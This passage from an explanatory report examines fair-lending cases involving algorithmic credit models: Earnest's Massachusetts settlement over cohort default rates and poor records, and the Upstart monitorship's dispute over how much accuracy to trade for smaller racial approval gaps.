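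The finding on discrimination is also narrower than it may sound. Suppose a bank gives a limit of $5,000 to anyone with a short credit record and $15,000 to anyone with a long one. If 60% of women and 30% of men have short records, the average limit is $9,000 for women and $12,000 for men. Comparing women and men with equivalent records would show no gap, because the bank applies one rule to everybody. But that comparison can't show whether the length of a record deserves so much weight, or whether another model would predict repayment as well with a smaller gap.

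### The case against Earnest

Earnest's alleged failures went much further. The company, which makes and refinances student loans, settled with the state for $2.5 million on 10 July 2025, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The settlement itself, the office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, gives the details. Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has ruled on them because the company settled.

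Until 13 September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the cohort default rate, a government figure for how often people who attended a particular college default on their student loans. Two applicants with the same income, debts and payment record could get different scores because other students from their colleges had defaulted at different rates. The attorney general alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points this way, which affected approvals and loan terms. A U.S. Senate review of lenders' use of education data notes that regulators had long warned about judging borrowers by their college, and that the CFPB had studied student lenders' use of default rates in 2012.

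Earnest's staff had chosen the model's variables and weights because they expected these to predict default, allegedly without firm procedures for deciding whether they would. The company also allegedly never tested its models for unequal effects. Its rules required someone to certify to the compliance officer that any new lending criterion met its fair lending policy, but the officer never received a certificate.

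Staff could also overrule the model. Earnest's rules required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve each exception, but until 2018 individual underwriters changed decisions and prices themselves, and Earnest had no established way of recording these changes. An underwriter could, for instance, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but gave no guidance on how to balance them, and some applicants in similar financial positions got different results.

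Earnest then designed its next model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce these decisions. Replacing people with a model may have made the decisions more consistent, but anyone who traced one of the model's refusals back to its origin might find an underwriter's judgement for which nobody had written down a reason.

The explanations given to applicants were allegedly wrong too. When employees refused someone, they chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu lacked some of the education variables that the models used, so employees picked a different reason when the real one was missing. Earnest later used software to generate the reasons. When the software failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the credit model had refused the applicant, without seeing how the model had reached its result. Applicants who received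 a wrong reason could have tried to fix something that had played no part in the decision.

Under the settlement, Earnest must stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings, and must no longer automatically refuse non-citizens who lack a green card. It must also:

- appoint a team, with a named chair, to oversee its models
- test them for fair lending problems every year and after events such as a model update
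- keep an inventory of each model's algorithm, data, parameters, dates of use and test results
- keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it and, for loans it makes, the repayment history
- use interpretable models and check that the reasons in each refusal notice are accurate
- report on its compliance to the attorney general, with annual reports for three years after the first

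Earnest must keep its records of lending decisions for four years, rather than the 25 months that federal rules generally require. Its written policies must also make teams accountable for "documenting all decision making" when they develop new models. This comes closer than anything in federal law to the fifth premise of the argument examined here, that lenders should record and justify their modelling decisions. But the settlement doesn't explicitly require the records to include reasons or rejected alternatives. An investigator could use the inventory to find out which model was used to refuse someone and what data it was trained on, but not why its builders chose it over another. And if a test reveals a gap between groups, the settlement gives Earnest no guidance on how much accuracy to give up to narrow it.

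### Upstart's agreement with its critics

Upstart runs an online platform that uses machine learning to approve and price loans, which partner banks and investors fund. Its model considers applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report which concluded that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve minorities. Upstart disputed this. The group and the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation, then negotiated with the company, and on 1 December 2020 the three signed the LDF's *Auditing Agreement* (2020).

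Upstart agreed to pay up to $1.75 million for an independent monitor, the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax, and to give the firm the data it needed. The fee couldn't depend on what the firm found. In return, the two groups promised not to sue Upstart over lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. Upstart also promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations, but if it refused, the groups could do little more than end the agreement, which would free them to sue. The public versions of the monitor's reports couldn't include specific test results.

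Under a 2020 letter that gave it some protection from enforcement, Upstart already had to send a regulator, the CFPB, documentation of its model, test the model for unequal effects and research less discriminatory alternatives. The agreement added a monitor that would publish at least part of what it learned.

By then Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by what their graduates earned. It also adjusted the earnings figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to the same minority group. Suppose graduates of those colleges earn $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earn $50,000. A minority college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above the average for its type, so Upstart would treat it like a college of the other type whose graduates earn $55,000. In effect, Upstart decided that the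 earnings gap between the two types of college shouldn't count against an applicant, but that gaps within each type could. The monitor didn't test whether these changes had made the results fairer.

### How the monitor tested the model

Upstart's model predicts how likely someone is to default or to repay early. It turns the prediction into an interest rate and approves the loan if a partner bank accepts a rate that high. A bank with a low maximum rate will therefore tend to show a gap between groups in approvals, while a bank with a higher maximum may approve more people but show a gap in the rates they pay.

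Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) explains how the firm looked for both kinds of gap. The firm inferred race using BISG, counting each applicant fractionally in several groups, and inferred sex from first names. It then divided each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group and searched for alternatives if the ratio was below 0.90. The ratio of 0.85 in the earlier two-group example would trigger a search, although it passes the more familiar threshold of 0.8. The firm thought the stricter threshold suited automated models because a lender can change and retest them more easily than an employer can change how it hires.

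Unlike New York's regulator, the monitor chose not to limit the comparison to people with similar credit records, reasoning that even a legitimate credit criterion can contribute to a gap that another model would avoid.

The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, but the agreement kept the exact figure out of the public reports. Interest rates also differed somewhat for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but by less than the monitor's threshold. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) states that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". That isn't quite what the monitor found, because it treats differences below the threshold as no differences.

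Upstart called the gap in approvals "an industry-wide challenge" and attributed it to decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That inequity may well explain the gap, but it doesn't justify the model, because another model might produce a smaller gap despite the same inequity.

The monitor searched for an alternative model by using software to try many combinations of Upstart's variables and training settings. It wouldn't recommend a model that created a substantial gap for another group, though it allowed small losses. In its example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 68% to 88% and lowers the ratio for women from 99% to 98%. Without a threshold for a substantial gap, the small loss for women could rule out this model despite the much larger gain for Black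 applicants.

The monitor also checked whether any variable was standing in for race, sex or age, and found no good evidence of this. But it could examine only one variable at a time, so it would miss cases where a machine-learning model combines several individually harmless variables into something that identifies a group.

### How much accuracy to give up

The search produced two serious candidates. The third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), calls them Model 2 and Model 4. Upstart measures accuracy with an error score that it keeps secret, and a lower score means a more accurate model.

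| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Partners' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each loan, so either model would have directly increased Upstart's income. Its partners would have borne the loss and might then have taken their money elsewhere. The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model predicts perfectly, but it overestimated defaults in the monitor's tests.

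The monitor thought Model 2 was probably accurate enough and Model 4 was not. Upstart disagreed with the standard it used. The two sides measured the same thing differently, and an example with invented figures shows how both could have calculated correctly. Suppose Upstart divides its past loans into five parts and tests each model on one part at a time after training it on the other four.

| Part used for the test | Current model's error | Alternative's error | Difference |
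|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 470 | 474 | 4 |
| 2 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| 5 | 530 | 535 | 5 |
| Average | 500 | 504.8 | 4.8 |

The monitor looked at how much the current model's error varies. The standard deviation of the five results is about 22.4, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of 10, the figure the monitor calculated for Upstart's real model. If Upstart repeated the test on similar data, the average would fall between 490 and 510 about 68% of the time, a range that includes the alternative's 504.8. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted this much uncertainty when it adopted its model, so Upstart could hardly claim that a model within the range would fail to meet its needs.

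Upstart looked at the last column. The alternative does worse on every part by almost the same amount, and the standard error of the difference is only 0.2, so it is plainly less accurate on this measure.

Upstart's method is better for judging which model is more accurate, because a consistent difference between two models can be detected even when it is smaller than the variation in their results from test to test. The monitor's range also depends on the amount of testing. Upstart normally runs at least 15 tests, which would shrink the range from 10 points to about 5 and leave Model 2 only just inside it, though the monitor thought 5 was probably too narrow because the tests overlap. It would be strange if a lender could reduce how much accuracy it had to give up for fairness by testing its model more often.

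The monitor's best evidence was a test suggesting that small differences in accuracy may not last. It trained two simplified models on older loans, one of them with a smaller racial gap. On loans from the same period, the fairer model's error was 8.9 points higher. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the fairer model did better on two of the five parts. If that is typical, a fairer model won't always be much less accurate on later loans. But the later loans covered a single quarter, and the test wasn't independent because the monitor had used data from that quarter to decide which variables to remove.

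The monitor had a stronger objection to Upstart's standard. A lender picks its current model because it scores best on the lender's chosen measure, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. A lender that accepts only alternatives that do at least as well will rarely adopt one, and the monitor warned that its tests risk becoming "window-dressing".

Some other lenders tolerate a 5% decline in accuracy before they rebuild a model, and apply the same limit to fairer alternatives. Upstart replied that it couldn't accept this limit because its business depends on giving investors the most accurate predictions possible. Under its own rules, it usually replaced a model only for an improvement of at least one point. This suggests that it could also ignore a loss of up to one point in a fairer model, though the monitor wanted it to accept a much larger loss.

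Neither method can determine how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller gap. Suppose both sides had agreed that Model 2 would cost investors exactly 3.6% of their profit and bring a known number of Black borrowers a loan. They could still have disagreed about whether the loans were worth the lost profit. The law didn't settle the matter. Under the effects test, an alternative had to meet the lender's need "as well", and the monitor accepted that a court might agree with Upstart. The monitor presented its own standard mostly as a prediction of what a court was likely to accept, while Upstart presented its standard as sound statistics, and both made a choice between values look more technical than it was.

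The dispute also involved a choice about what the models should predict. Upstart's error score covers early repayment as well as default, because investors earn less interest when borrowers repay early. When the monitor tested the models on default alone, Model 2 did as well as the existing model. The test was fairly coarse, but it suggests that much of Model 2's extra error came from predicting who would repay early. If so, the accuracy at stake was largely the ability to spot people like Cara, who paid off her loan after two months and cost her lender money. A lender has a serious reason to avoid loans that people can't repay, since default hurts borrowers too, but a much weaker reason to accept a wider racial gap in order to avoid people who repay early.

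Upstart never had to decide about Model 2, because it updated its model before the monitor finished. The monitor could then only recommend that Upstart apply the same standard to future models, and Upstart declined. The project ended in an impasse on 27 March 2024 with the fourth report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model*.

By then, Upstart had adopted nearly everything else. It had improved the tests for unequal effects that it ran before every update, used the 0.90 threshold, checked variables for proxies and limited the influence of some that could reveal an older applicant's age. It also developed a new way to search for fairer models, but planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, because of the cost. Upstart told the monitor that its approach could narrow gaps substantially, but the monitor hadn't verified this. Upstart also proposed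 a special programme with lower rates for disadvantaged applicants, but the two groups and the monitor decided not to take part.

### What three US cases can't show

The bank behind the Apple Card had reasons for its decisions but failed to give them to its customers. If the allegations are right, Earnest often had no recorded reasons to give. Upstart could supply explanations and test results but still couldn't persuade its critics that it had struck the right balance. Better explanations would have helped in the Apple Card case and better records in Earnest's, but Upstart and its critics already knew more about the model than almost any applicant or regulator will.

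Even in Upstart's case, the monitor assumed without examining it that the model served a legitimate business need, and asked only whether a fairer model could serve that need too. The public can't judge how serious a loss of 4.8 points is, because nobody outside the process knows what a point measures.

These lenders were not chosen at random. The people who drew attention to the Apple Card had large audiences and generally good access to credit. Campaigners were already worried about Upstart's use of education data, and Upstart agreed to the tests, which a company with more to hide might not have done. The cases therefore can't show how often lenders explain badly, keep poor records or use models they can't justify. They also provide little evidence about whether outside pressure makes lending fairer. Upstart's final report describes better procedures, but not a smaller gap for Black applicants.

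Experience elsewhere may differ, since the European court cases on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria each began with one refused customer, without a campaign or a regulator's investigation. But those cases concerned explanations, and the court didn't decide whether the companies' scoring criteria were good.

In the United States, critics now have less leverage over lenders. The groups that negotiated with Upstart complained of unequal effects and offered not to sue under two federal laws. Since the CFPB removed the effects test, such an offer has mattered less to a company that makes personal loans. Part of Massachusetts's case against Earnest would also be harder to make now, because the state argued that using the cohort default rate broke federal credit law and therefore state law. The state also argued that using the variable was itself an unfair practice, and a state can still bring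 that claim.
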